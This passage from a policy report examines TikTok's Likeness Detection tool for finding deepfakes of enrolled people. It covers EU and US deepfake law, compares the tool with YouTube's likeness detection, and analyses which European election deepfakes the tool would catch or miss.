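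| Danish likeness bill | Anyone who shares a realistic imitation, and TikTok once notified | Lack of consent | Not in force |

### When a report counts as a legal notice

Article 16 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires TikTok to let anyone submit an electronic notice about content they consider illegal. The form must make it easy for the sender to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, provide their name and email address, and state that they believe the notice is accurate and complete.

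A report from the Likeness Detection dashboard already identifies the video, and TikTok has verified the sender's identity. If the form also asked for a statement of good faith and an explanation of why the video is illegal, the report could serve as a legal notice. TikTok has not said whether it does. An enrolled person who only ticks a box for misleading AI content is asking TikTok to apply its Community Guidelines. That isn't a legal notice, because it doesn't say that the video is illegal or explain why.

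The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not itself make deepfakes illegal. It relies on other EU laws and the laws of each member state to define illegal content, so the same video can be legal in one country and illegal in another.

According to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), French criminal law covers AI content that shows a person's image or words without consent, unless it is obviously artificial or labeled as such. Italy's 2025 AI law made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without consent, AI fakes that could deceive people.

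The French offence probably wouldn't apply to the AI video in which an Italian candidate appears to endorse her rival, because the uploader had labelled it. The Italian offence has no express exception for labelled videos, but the uploader could argue that the label prevented anyone from being fooled. TikTok's own rules against false endorsements are easier to apply than either law, so the candidate should cite them as well as the law.

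A legal notice is still worth sending because it can affect TikTok's liability. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal posts they don't know about. A notice gives TikTok that knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". TikTok must then act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. A deepfake of a minister promoting an obvious investment scam would probably meet this test. The parody song about the unbuilt hospital would not, because a reviewer would have to weigh satire against the candidate's rights.

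TikTok must confirm that it has received a notice and report its decision "without undue delay". It must also say whether it used automated means to decide. Germany used to give large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, but the DSA replaced that system in 2024. If a candidate reports a clear fake on the Friday before a Sunday vote, a timely decision should surely come before the polls open, but she couldn't get a court to confirm that until long after the election.

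A person can get a faster answer by asking a "trusted flagger" to send the notice. Trusted flaggers are organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise in spotting illegal content, and platforms must give their notices priority.

TikTok must also publish how many legal notices it receives and the median time it takes to act on them. If it treats reports from the dashboard as ordinary Community Guidelines reports, those figures won't include them, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how well the tool works.

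### Reasons, complaints and outside review

When TikTok removes a video, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader its reasons, whether it relied on the law or on its own rules. Where relevant, TikTok must say whether it acted on a legal notice, but it should name the sender only when strictly necessary. A satirist could therefore be told that somebody had reported her song as illegal, but not that the report came from the politician in the song.

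TikTok may not have to explain an AI label to the uploader, because Article 17 covers restrictions on visibility, payments and accounts. If TikTok wrongly labelled the genuine recording of the candidate insulting a farmer's village as AI-generated, the uploader might have no right to an explanation.

Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to TikTok about a decision, free of charge. Both uploaders and enrolled people can use it. It covers decisions "whether or not to remove" content, under the law or the platform's rules, so a candidate has a good argument for using it even if her original report cited only the Community Guidelines. TikTok can't use software alone to decide these complaints.

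Under Article 21, either side can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. TikTok must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, which is far too slow for a fake that appears two weeks before a vote. The process could still help a politician who repeatedly faces the same kind of fake.

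The DSA also gives critics some protection from politicians who report their posts. After a warning, TikTok must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. This should deter a politician's office from reporting every unflattering clip as illegal, but not from sending complaints that are weak yet arguable.

### Election risks and labels

The DSA has stricter rules for very large platforms, which have included TikTok since 2023. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

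Article 35 of the DSA lists measures that platforms may use, including putting prominent markings on realistic deepfakes and giving users an easy way to flag them. Because this is one option among several, the DSA doesn't strictly require TikTok to label every deepfake. But if TikTok made no serious effort to label them before an election, it would have trouble persuading the Commission that its measures were effective. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election.

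TikTok also reports under an EU disinformation code that is now part of the DSA framework. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) covers 30 European countries in the first half of 2025. Creators labelled more than 8.7 million AI videos, and TikTok automatically labelled about 5.5 million. TikTok removed fewer than 25,000 pieces of AI content for breaking its rules, down 53% from the previous period. Greer, a TikTok policy director, presents the drop as progress, but it could also mean that TikTok was missing more fakes.

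TikTok also banned nearly 3,000 accounts that impersonated governments, politicians or parties. It could point the Commission to a tool that helps politicians find such accounts, which may be partly why it emphasised elections when it presented Likeness Detection in London.

### Who the AI Act binds

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and they bind those who provide or use AI systems. Hosting a video that somebody else made with AI does not put TikTok in either group. Some reports on the November launch give the impression that EU law now requires TikTok to label all AI content. CP24 mentions a requirement for deepfakes and other AI-generated content to carry labels, without saying who must add them. Kitson writes that the Act requires clear labels on synthetic content and came into force on 2 August, but it came into force in 2024.

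Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a way that software can read, though the mark may be invisible to viewers. This EU duty now applies to all generators. It took effect on 2 August 2026 for new ones, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, as Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* explains. The EU did not postpone this duty. It applies, for example, to a political party that publishes a deepfake of a rival. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a student who makes a deepfake for fun probably doesn't have to disclose it. For obvious satire or art,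 a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

A missing label doesn't by itself make a video illegal content under the DSA. According to the AI Act's preamble, platforms should judge legality by the rules on the content itself. A candidate who reports an unlabelled fake therefore needs another legal reason for its removal.

Article 50 binds TikTok as a maker of AI tools. If someone makes a video of a senator with one of TikTok's own AI effects, TikTok must ensure that the file carries a machine-readable mark. ByteDance has the same duty for its generators in apps such as CapCut and Dreamina. The invisible watermarks and metadata that the public file checker reads are such marks. TikTok would also have to disclose any deepfake it made for its own advertising.

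Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Since 2 December, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The ban applies to the tools that make such images, not to platforms that only host them.

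### The American 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. They must now remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes that the rule covers both real and AI-made images. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about.

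A valid Take It Down request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person shown didn't consent, and contact details. Someone else, such as a senator's staff, can send it with the victim's authorisation. A report from the Likeness Detection dashboard may not include all four items, so anyone who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves there should also send a Take It Down request.

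The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct. The 48-hour deadline doesn't apply to a fake video of the senator taking a bribe, even if it badly damages her campaign.

### The NO FAKES Act and state laws

The NO FAKES Act would cover that bribe video. It would give everyone in the US a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People and companies that made or distributed an unauthorised replica could be liable, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* reports that platforms would have to remove replicas after a valid notice, with exceptions for news and parody, and that uploaders would have a way to object.

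The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, but it still needed votes in the full Senate and the House of Representatives. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous vote may overstate support for the bill. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, while a Democrat drew attention to the bill's demands on platforms.

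For now, Americans mostly rely on state laws. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to the commercial use of their name or image. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024, also protects voices against AI imitation. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, but the rule covers only performers who are not recognisable as a real person, so it doesn't help a politician whose face somebody has copied.

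State laws are also hard to enforce against platforms. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, except in some areas such as intellectual property. Federal courts disagree about whether the right of publicity falls within that exception. The appeals court that covers California ruled that it does not. In 2021, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that it does, in a case brought by a television presenter whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The same video could therefore create a legal risk for TikTok in Pennsylvania but not in California.

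A 2024 California law required large platforms to remove certain deceptive videos of election candidates within 72 hours of a report. A federal judge ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 blocked the law.

### Denmark's bill

Under the DSA, the enrolled person has to find a law that the deepfake breaks. Denmark wants to make that easier by giving people a right to their own appearance and voice. Its bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person without consent, and would protect them until 50 years after their death. The ban would apply even if the imitation wasn't defamatory or sexual and didn't cost the person any money.

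The government had expected the law to take effect in July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe hopes it can take effect at the new year. Parliament must approve it first.

The law would work through the DSA. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) explains that it would give people a clearer legal basis for their notices to platforms. If a Danish mayor found a realistic AI video of herself breakdancing, she could report it as illegal simply because she hadn't agreed to it. TikTok's current rules might well allow such a video. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, the regulators who enforce the DSA could fine TikTok if it ignored her notice.

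Satire would remain legal in most cases. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) says the exception also covers parody and political or social criticism, but not misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe told B.T. that the line would be hard to draw and that this would fall to the courts. Someone had used a photograph from her profile to make a video in which she seemed to speak, and she objected even though it might have been labelled as satire. TikTok's reviewers would have to decide many such cases long before a court did.

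The protection would also apply only in Denmark, so TikTok could comply by blocking the mayor's video there and leaving it visible in Sweden. According to Karttunen, critics of the bill argue that existing privacy, defamation and criminal laws already cover many harmful deepfakes, and that governments should concentrate on enforcing them. This objection is fair for scams and sexual fakes, but less so for a realistic video that is merely unauthorised.

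Cyprus's parliament added a similar right to the country's copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. A Cypriot politician who finds a deepfake of herself may already have the kind of legal claim that Danish politicians are waiting for.

### Does any law require a face search?

None of these laws requires TikTok to offer a tool that searches for people's faces. Article 8 of the DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post or to look for illegal activity.

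Courts can order narrower searches. The Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek sued Facebook over a defamatory post, and in 2019 the EU's highest court held that a national court could order a platform to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones if the platform didn't have to assess each one independently. A court could probably order TikTok to remove copies of a particular deepfake on the same basis. Searching for every AI video of a politician is different, because somebody has to judge whether each new video is illegal.

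TikTok therefore goes beyond its legal duties by searching for enrolled people's faces. Article 7 of the DSA makes this less risky for the company, because a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. European privacy law may still limit how TikTok examines the faces of people who haven't enrolled.

Platforms' legal duties could change without a new law. Very large platforms must take effective measures against election risks, and the Commission may expect more of them as better tools become available. If likeness searches worked well on both YouTube and TikTok, a very large platform that didn't offer them might have to explain how else it protected candidates. For now, TikTok can decide who may enroll, and it could restrict or close the tool as long as it dealt with election risks in other ways.

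## What has YouTube's similar tool shown so far?

YouTube's likeness detection is the closest preview of TikTok's tool. Ordinary creators have had access since October 2025, and YouTube has explained in some detail how it works. YouTube says that most of the videos the tool finds are harmless and that creators ask it to remove few of them, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate or a count of removals.

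### From film stars to all adults

In December 2024, YouTube announced that it was working on the technology with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube planned to test it with actors and top athletes before popular creators. Accounts differ on whether the creator test began in 2024 or 2025, but 2025 is more likely because the December announcement scheduled all testing for that year. By April 2025, YouTube had named six participating channels, including MrBeast and Doctor Mike.

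Most creators waited longer for access than the headlines suggested. In mid-September 2025, Axios reported that YouTube had expanded the tool to everyone in its Partner Program, whose members can earn money from their videos. The first of them got access on 21 October. MacRumors (2025) reported that YouTube began with those who might need the tool soonest and planned to reach the rest by January 2026. TikTok's "global" launch to a handful of creators may likewise come months before most creators get access.

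YouTube's pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists started on 10 March 2026. YouTube would not tell reporters who was in it, even when they asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*.

On 21 April, YouTube opened the tool to entertainers and their agents. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) says they didn't need a YouTube channel. In May, the company began extending access to everyone aged 18 or over. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) notes that YouTube would treat almost any eligible user as a creator. A local candidate who wasn't in the March pilot could therefore presumably enroll as an ordinary adult, unless she lived in a country where the tool isn't available.

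YouTube has also started to add voice detection. In September, it said it would use speaking voices to make matches more accurate, starting later in 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). On 4 December, it announced a search for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices, which will be of little use to politicians (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

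### What an enrolled person sees

To enroll, a person agrees to a biometric search, provides a government ID and records a short video of their face. YouTube says the check can take up to five days, which is a long wait for a candidate who discovers a deepfake in the last week of a campaign. The tool wouldn't find that deepfake anyway, because it searches only new uploads.

The matches appear in a list that the person can filter by views or channel size. A busy press office could start with the most-watched videos, but it might then miss a new deepfake that is just beginning to spread.

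For each match, the person can ask for removal under YouTube's privacy rules, file a copyright request or archive the video. Archiving takes the video off the review list but leaves it on YouTube. If the person asks for removal, YouTube may show its reviewers a still from the enrollment video so they can check whose face is in the matched video. This should help them reject requests based on false matches.

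The list can include genuine footage of the person, which YouTube won't remove under its privacy rules. The person has to rely on copyright instead, which rarely helps politicians because other people own most of the footage of them.

YouTube also tells users not to worry if the list is empty, since this "simply indicates that we haven't detected unauthorized use". It asks people to report any deepfakes the tool missed.

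### What YouTube keeps

YouTube keeps the face video, the person's legal name and the template of their face for up to three years after they last signed in, so it can hold an active user's data for as long as they stay enrolled. It deletes the data if they turn the tool off. Information from the ID document stays in the person's Google payments profile until they delete it, whereas TikTok promised during its US test not to retain ID documents.

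YouTube also scans the faces of people who haven't enrolled, including children, then discards the data. Its legal basis is consent for enrolled people and "legitimate interests" for everyone else. In European law, legitimate interests can justify many uses of personal data, but they aren't an exception to the ban on using biometric data to identify people. YouTube therefore seems to depend on the argument that it isn't identifying people who haven't enrolled. Europe's privacy regulators rejected that argument in their example of the hotel and its VIPs.

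The sign-up terms have put some people off. CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025) reported fears that Google's general privacy policy would let it train AI on creators' faces. YouTube replied that Google had never done so and that it was reviewing the wording of the sign-up form. The heads of Vermillio and Loti, two companies that look for unauthorised likenesses online, told CNBC they wouldn't advise clients to enroll. Both companies have a financial interest in that advice because they sell services that compete with YouTube's free tool, but the wording they objected to did exist.

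### What YouTube removes

A video qualifies for removal only if it shows a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person. YouTube then considers several factors:

- whether viewers can see a label saying that the content is altered or synthetic
- whether the person can be uniquely identified
- whether the video is parody or satire, or has other value to the public
- whether it shows a public figure in sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate

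YouTube hasn't published how much weight it gives each factor. The criteria are older than the tool, since Tubefilter (2024) described them in July 2024. Likeness detection changed how people find videos but left the test for removing them much the same. When YouTube admitted politicians to the pilot, it warned them that "detection does not guarantee removal".

The Italian candidate with three videos in her TikTok dashboard would probably get similar decisions from YouTube. The AI video in which she endorses a rival is realistic and fits the last factor exactly. Her song about the hospital is parody, and the phone recording isn't synthetic. The label on the endorsement would count slightly in the uploader's favour, but YouTube would probably still remove the video.

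She might have to wait, though. In 2024, YouTube gave the uploader 48 hours to edit or delete the video before reviewing the complaint. If that rule still applies and the vote is on a Sunday, YouTube might not review a complaint made on Friday evening until the polls are closing.

A "likeness claim" on YouTube can now block a video completely, according to PPC Land (2026). In August 2026, YouTube announced four grounds on which uploaders can dispute such a claim: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, it wasn't altered or made with AI, or the person isn't in it. Whoever posted the candidate's phone recording could use the third ground.

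A likeness claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel. Uploaders will be able to see who filed it, which could help satirists notice if one minister's office keeps objecting to their work. But YouTube hasn't disclosed how many disputes succeed, and it is unclear whether YouTube staff review a claim before the video is removed.

### Why so few requests for removal?

In December 2025, Amjad Hanif, the YouTube vice president in charge of products for creators, told CNBC that removals were low because many creators chose to leave the videos up. He said the most common response was "I've looked at it, but I'm OK with it". In March 2026, Axios reported that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the past year. According to Hanif, most of what the tool found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

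No later figures seem to be public. No results from the politicians' pilot seem to be public either, although it began almost eight months before the US midterm elections. There also appears to be no independent test of the tool's accuracy.

Low removal numbers could mean that harmful deepfakes are rare, that the tool misses them, or that people see them and don't report them. The table uses made-up figures to show how each explanation could produce the same result. In every row, the tool returns 1,000 matches and people ask YouTube to remove 50 of them.

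| Explanation | Harmful fakes posted | Harmful fakes found | Removal requests | Harmless matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful fakes are rare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| The tool misses most of them | 200 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| People don't report most of them | 200 | 200 | 50 | 800 |

In the top row, people report every harmful fake. In the other two rows, three quarters of the harmful fakes go unreported and stay up. In all three cases, Hanif could truthfully say that most matches were benign and removal requests were few.

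He has seen data that his critics haven't, so his account deserves some weight. It is also plausible, because fans make a lot of affectionate AI clips of popular creators, and some of the matches are real footage, which nobody can get removed under the privacy rules.

But people who archive a video aren't necessarily happy with it. They may have expected YouTube to refuse a request, or decided that the form wasn't worth the trouble. The "most common action" also leaves out matches that nobody acted on, including those that nobody opened.

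Agents and rights advocates told CNBC that confusion and lack of awareness were more likely explanations than comfort with AI content. Lack of awareness can explain why few people enroll, and therefore why YouTube's total removals are low. Confusion about the three options is a more believable reason why people who have already submitted an ID and a face video would ignore the results.

Neither side's account covers missed deepfakes, because people can't archive or report a match they never receive. YouTube could use its own records to estimate how many the tool misses, by counting successful complaints from enrolled people about videos it hadn't found. That count would still leave out deepfakes nobody noticed.

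Outsiders could test the tool directly by having volunteers enroll, post deepfakes of themselves from other accounts and count how many appear in their lists. Indicator tested AI labels in a similar way. PPC Land reports that likeness claims can apply even to private videos, so the volunteers might not have to make the deepfakes public.

It seems that most matches are harmless for most creators, and that nobody outside YouTube knows how many harmful deepfakes the tool misses. For some creators, though, most matches may not be harmless. Mikhail Varshavski, the physician behind Doctor Mike, told CNBC that he used the tool to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. He worries about deepfakes that give viewers bad medical advice in his name. He found his first one on TikTok, where a copy of him was promoting a "miracle" supplement.

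Politicians, like Varshavski, depend on people believing what they say, so they might want more videos removed than the average creator does. They might also have more requests refused, since so much of what people make about them is satire.

YouTube is considering letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, as copyright owners can through its Content ID system. This could soon make the removal figures even harder to interpret, because some creators would leave a video up to earn money from it.

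### YouTube and TikTok compared

| | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enroll | Adults, in countries where the tool is available | Public figures and creators TikTok considers eligible; only a handful of users in November 2026 |
| Identity check | Government ID and face video | Outside verification company; ID and live selfie in the US test |
| What it searches | New uploads, for faces; singing voices for some artists since December 2026 | AI-generated content, for faces; new uploads in the US test |
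| What users can do | Request removal, file a copyright request or archive the video | Report a video or account |
| Published results | No figures; YouTube says removal requests are few and most matches benign | None |

YouTube's promises don't bind TikTok, even though the two tools look alike to users and Priyadarshini presented TikTok's July test as a response to YouTube's. TikTok may keep the data on unmatched faces for longer than YouTube does, or not keep it at all. YouTube decided to admit every adult 17 months after announcing its project, but TikTok won't necessarily do the same by the spring of 2028.

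Hanif's description of the matches may not apply to TikTok either. It came from creators, whereas TikTok is promoting its tool to European politicians. The mix of matches also depends on how each company separates AI videos from real ones, and TikTok hasn't explained how it does this.

YouTube's difficulty excluding genuine footage is more likely to carry over to TikTok. YouTube had years of experience with Content ID before it built likeness detection, yet in June 2026, more than a year after testing began, it was still warning users that real clips might appear in their results.

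## Which election deepfakes would the tool catch, and which would it miss?

Likeness Detection is most likely to help when a deepfake shows an enrolled candidate saying something false to the camera. It would probably miss a cloned voice, an invented presenter or a misleading cut from a real speech, all of which have already appeared in politics. Even when the tool works, many people may watch a fake before TikTok removes it.

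### The elections of 2027

AFP's report and Teletica's *TikTok lanza herramientas contra desinformación con IA antes de elecciones europeas* (2026) both name Italy, France and Greece as countries with elections in 2027. Only France has set its dates. The two rounds of its presidential election will be on 18 April and 2 May, according to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027*. LCP reports that the government has, for now, kept the second round on the day after May Day despite criticism.

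Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, has ruled out an early election. *Mitsotakis Rules Out Snap Election, Eyes Spring 2027 Vote* (Carassava, 2026) reports that he wants to hold the vote before Greece takes over the EU Council presidency on 1 July 2027. His office has narrowed the choice to 16 May or 13 June, according to Ta Nea's *Κλείδωσαν οι ημερομηνίες των εκλογών* (2026).

Italy's election date is the least certain. According to Becchi's *Non è ancora chiaro quando si voterà alle prossime elezioni politiche* (2026), the current parliament's term ends in October 2027, but some politicians want to vote in the spring, perhaps on the same day as the mayoral elections in Rome, Milan, Turin and Naples. Court challenges to the new electoral law could also affect the timing, according to Ottopagine's *Elezioni 2027, maggio o settembre* (2026).

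Gazeta Shqip's *Manipulimet me AI kërcënojnë zgjedhjet në Evropë, TikTok prezanton mjetin e ri* mentions nine other European countries that expect to vote within 12 months, while Закон і Бізнес writes of nine EU countries. Neither lists them, but the 2027 calendar includes at least these eight national votes:

| Country | Electing | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Parliament | 7 March |
| Finland | Parliament | 18 April |
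| France | President | 18 April and 2 May |
| Greece | Parliament | 16 May or 13 June, reportedly |
| Slovakia | Parliament | 25 September |
| Slovenia | President | By October |
| Poland | Parliament | By 11 November |
| Italy | Parliament | Undecided; spring or autumn |

Estonia votes only 15 weeks after TikTok announced the global launch, so many of its candidates may not have access to the tool in time. Before Estonia's local elections in October 2025, TikTok gave the national regulator a dedicated channel for reporting content (TikTok, 2025). If TikTok does so again, a candidate who can't enroll could ask the regulator to pass on a complaint, though she would have to find the fake herself.

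### A fake withdrawal in Ireland

In the last days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, with AI versions of a newsreader and a political correspondent. According to Irish press reports, it reached tens of thousands of people in about six hours before Meta took it down. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission and later won easily.

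If somebody had posted the same video on TikTok and Connolly had enrolled, Likeness Detection would have had a good chance of catching it. Her face was clearly visible, AI had produced the whole scene, and a reviewer could have checked within minutes whether she was still running. Teletica reports that Tom Varghese, who leads TikTok's public policy on AI, has promised that the company will remove reported videos that break its rules on harmful, misleading or non-consensual depictions of people.

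Connolly's campaign might have heard about the original video without the tool, because a fake that popular soon reaches journalists and supporters. The tool could have been more useful for finding copies, especially on small accounts that nobody in the campaign followed. It could also have alerted the campaign while the original still had few views, if TikTok sends alerts soon after an upload.

The newsreader and correspondent could also have helped, if TikTok let them enroll. A fake bulletin may leave out the candidate and show a familiar journalist announcing that she has withdrawn. The candidate's enrollment would not help in that case, and the journalist would have to notice the match and report it.

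But the fake video of Connolly was on Facebook, and the tool searches only TikTok. A campaign that relied on Likeness Detection would have seen an empty dashboard while the video spread. The tool can't search private WhatsApp groups either, and TikTok can't remove a copy that somebody has already downloaded and sent to friends.

### A minister's altered speech

A clip that spread on TikTok and other networks in August 2025 seemed to show Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. On 19 August, she said the clip was a hoax made with a deepfake and incomplete pieces of her 7 August speech. In that speech, she had asked whether the state alone should pay teachers and lecturers or the public should contribute.

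Her face would have been easy to match, since much of the footage was genuine. TikTok might still have left the clip out of her results, because detectors often miss AI edits to real footage. Copies that misleadingly cut her words without using AI would fall outside the tool's stated purpose.

An alert could have helped her even if TikTok had taken days to review her report, because her staff could have published the full passage straight away and sent it to journalists. In a case like this, the alert may be more useful than the removal.

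At the end of August, looters broke into her house during nationwide protests over politicians' allowances and other grievances. The clip may have added to the anger at her, but she was also the minister responsible for unpopular budget decisions, and there is no good way to separate the clip's effect from theirs.

Misleading edits can work without AI. In 2019, someone slowed down a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, to make her sound drunk, and the edited version drew millions of views on Facebook. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found that only about 6% involved generative AI. This suggests that a tool limited to AI content would miss most election misinformation, although the collection isn't a random sample of what voters saw.

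### The voice of JD Vance

In March 2025, a supposedly leaked recording of the US vice-president, JD Vance, spread on TikTok and other platforms. A voice like his complained about Elon Musk, who was then working for the Trump administration. Vance's communications director called the recording "100% fake".

A search for faces would have missed the recording if the video showed only captions or a black screen. The tool might also have missed it if the video showed a photograph of Vance. The face matcher would have recognised him, but a detector that examined only the picture would have found an ordinary photograph. To catch the fake, TikTok would also have to check the sound for AI and connect that result with the face on screen.

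Audio fakes suit political scandals because people expect a secret recording to have poor sound and no pictures. Listeners also have fewer clues that a recording is fake, since they can't see a mouth moving oddly. A politician with little time to prepare for an election should therefore worry more about the tool's gap in audio detection than about the stylised or low-quality face swaps TikTok's matcher might miss.

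### The young women who wanted Poland to leave the EU

In December 2025, a TikTok account called Prawilne Polki posted videos of fictitious young women in patriotic clothes calling for Poland to leave the EU. Polish analysts said that the account had previously posted unrelated material in English and that its new videos got about 200,000 views in roughly two weeks. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok, and the account disappeared.

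Nobody could have enrolled to stop those videos, because the women in them weren't real. If one of the women had looked like an enrolled politician, the tool might have matched her by accident, but the politician would have had no impersonation to report. TikTok has to catch such accounts by other means, such as looking for unlabelled AI content or for accounts that suddenly change their name, language and subject.

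Invented people can be useful to propagandists because, like celebrities, they can win viewers' trust. A fake minister can announce a false policy, and a voter may also trust a stranger who seems to be her age and share her worries. The AI women weren't pretending to be anyone in particular, but their videos gave the impression that many young Poles wanted to leave the EU, which is harder to disprove than a single fake quotation.

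### Borrowed faces

Some propagandists use a real person's face for a character with a different name. In November 2025, NBC News reported on AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering. One of the soldiers had the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian streamer living in New York who had never fought for Ukraine. CTV News also reported on deepfakes that used Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation.

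In principle, Likeness Detection suits this kind of fake very well, because a face search doesn't depend on the caption. Gubanov would have had no reason to search for videos about Ukrainian soldiers, and searching for his name wouldn't have found one that didn't mention him. But the tool would have worked only if he had enrolled, and a forger can choose from millions of people who haven't.

Even if the tool's main aim is to protect elections, TikTok has good reason to admit creators as well as politicians, because a fake meant to hurt a politician may not show that politician. It might instead use the face of a make-up artist in Toronto who has no interest in politics and doesn't think of herself as a target, and TikTok might need her help to find it.

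Propagandists can also avoid the tool by using an invented narrator or a cloned voice, which it doesn't search for, if that serves their purpose just as well. If most leading politicians enrolled, fakes of their faces might become less common on TikTok while other kinds became more common. A fall in matches would then be weak evidence that voters were seeing fewer fakes.

### How fast does a fake find its audience?

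A post's half-life is the time it takes to get half its lifetime views. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), by Jürgen Pfeffer, Daniel Matter and Anahit Sargsyan, used view counts from Twitter, now X, and found a half-life of about 80 minutes for a typical post. TikTok videos probably have longer half-lives, because TikTok recommends them to people who don't follow the account and may do so days after the upload. No comparably reliable figure for TikTok seems to exist.

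The half-life matters because each stage of a likeness report takes time. Suppose a fake goes up in the evening and the candidate gets a notice two hours later. Her press officer sees the notice eight hours later, the next morning, and TikTok takes another eight hours to decide, so the video stays up for 18 hours. If her staff are watching the dashboard and TikTok treats the report as urgent, the process might take three hours.

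If the number of views still to come halves in each half-life *h*, the share of its eventual views that a video has had after *t* hours is:

share = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

For a half-life of six hours and removal after 18 hours, this gives 1 − 2^(−3), or about 88%. The half-lives in this table are invented, except for the 80 minutes.

| Half-life | Views before removal at 3 hours | Views before removal at 18 hours |
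|---|---:|---:|
| 80 minutes | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 hours | 29% | 88% |
| 24 hours | 8% | 41% |
| 3 days | 3% | 16% |

If TikTok videos have a half-life like Twitter's, even the fast process would come too late for most viewers, but if their half-life is 24 hours, even the slow process would prevent more than half of the views. TikTok could settle much of this question by publishing how many views reported videos have when the person depicted gets a notice and when TikTok removes the videos.

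In *The Effectiveness of Moderating Harmful Online Content* (2023), Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu modelled how posts spread and found that removing harmful content within 24 hours could reduce harm even on a platform as fast as Twitter. Removing a viral post early also prevents some of the sharing that would have followed. However, the last remaining copies of a fake may be much harder to find than the first.

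There may be little time to catch a deepfake posted just before a French election. Campaigning must stop at midnight on the Friday before a vote. In 2017, hackers published thousands of emails and files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign only hours before that deadline, which left the campaign little time to respond in public. A deepfake posted at midnight on the Friday before the second round in 2027 would have 44 hours to spread before the last polling stations close. The Saturday in between is May Day, when many people who might notice or check the video will be off work.

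An 18-hour process would remove that fake by Saturday evening. This would be far better than leaving it up until Monday, but some voters would already have seen it, and the candidate would have had little freedom to answer it. So campaigns should decide before the final weekend who will watch the dashboard and who may file a report.

### What TikTok's election figures show

TikTok says it has worked to protect more than 200 elections since 2020. *Safety on TikTok 2024* (TikTok, 2024) reports that the company removed more than 2,600 pieces of content under its civic and election rules around that year's European Parliament elections. That is an average of fewer than 100 for each of the 27 countries. The number could be low because few people broke the rules or because TikTok missed many who did.

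Greer reports that 90% of the content TikTok removed under those rules in 30 European countries in the first half of 2025 had no views, up from 75%. Croatia, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Romania held elections during that time. Removal before the first view is a good result for the material TikTok found, since no reporting tool can act faster. But the remaining 10% could include videos with very large audiences.

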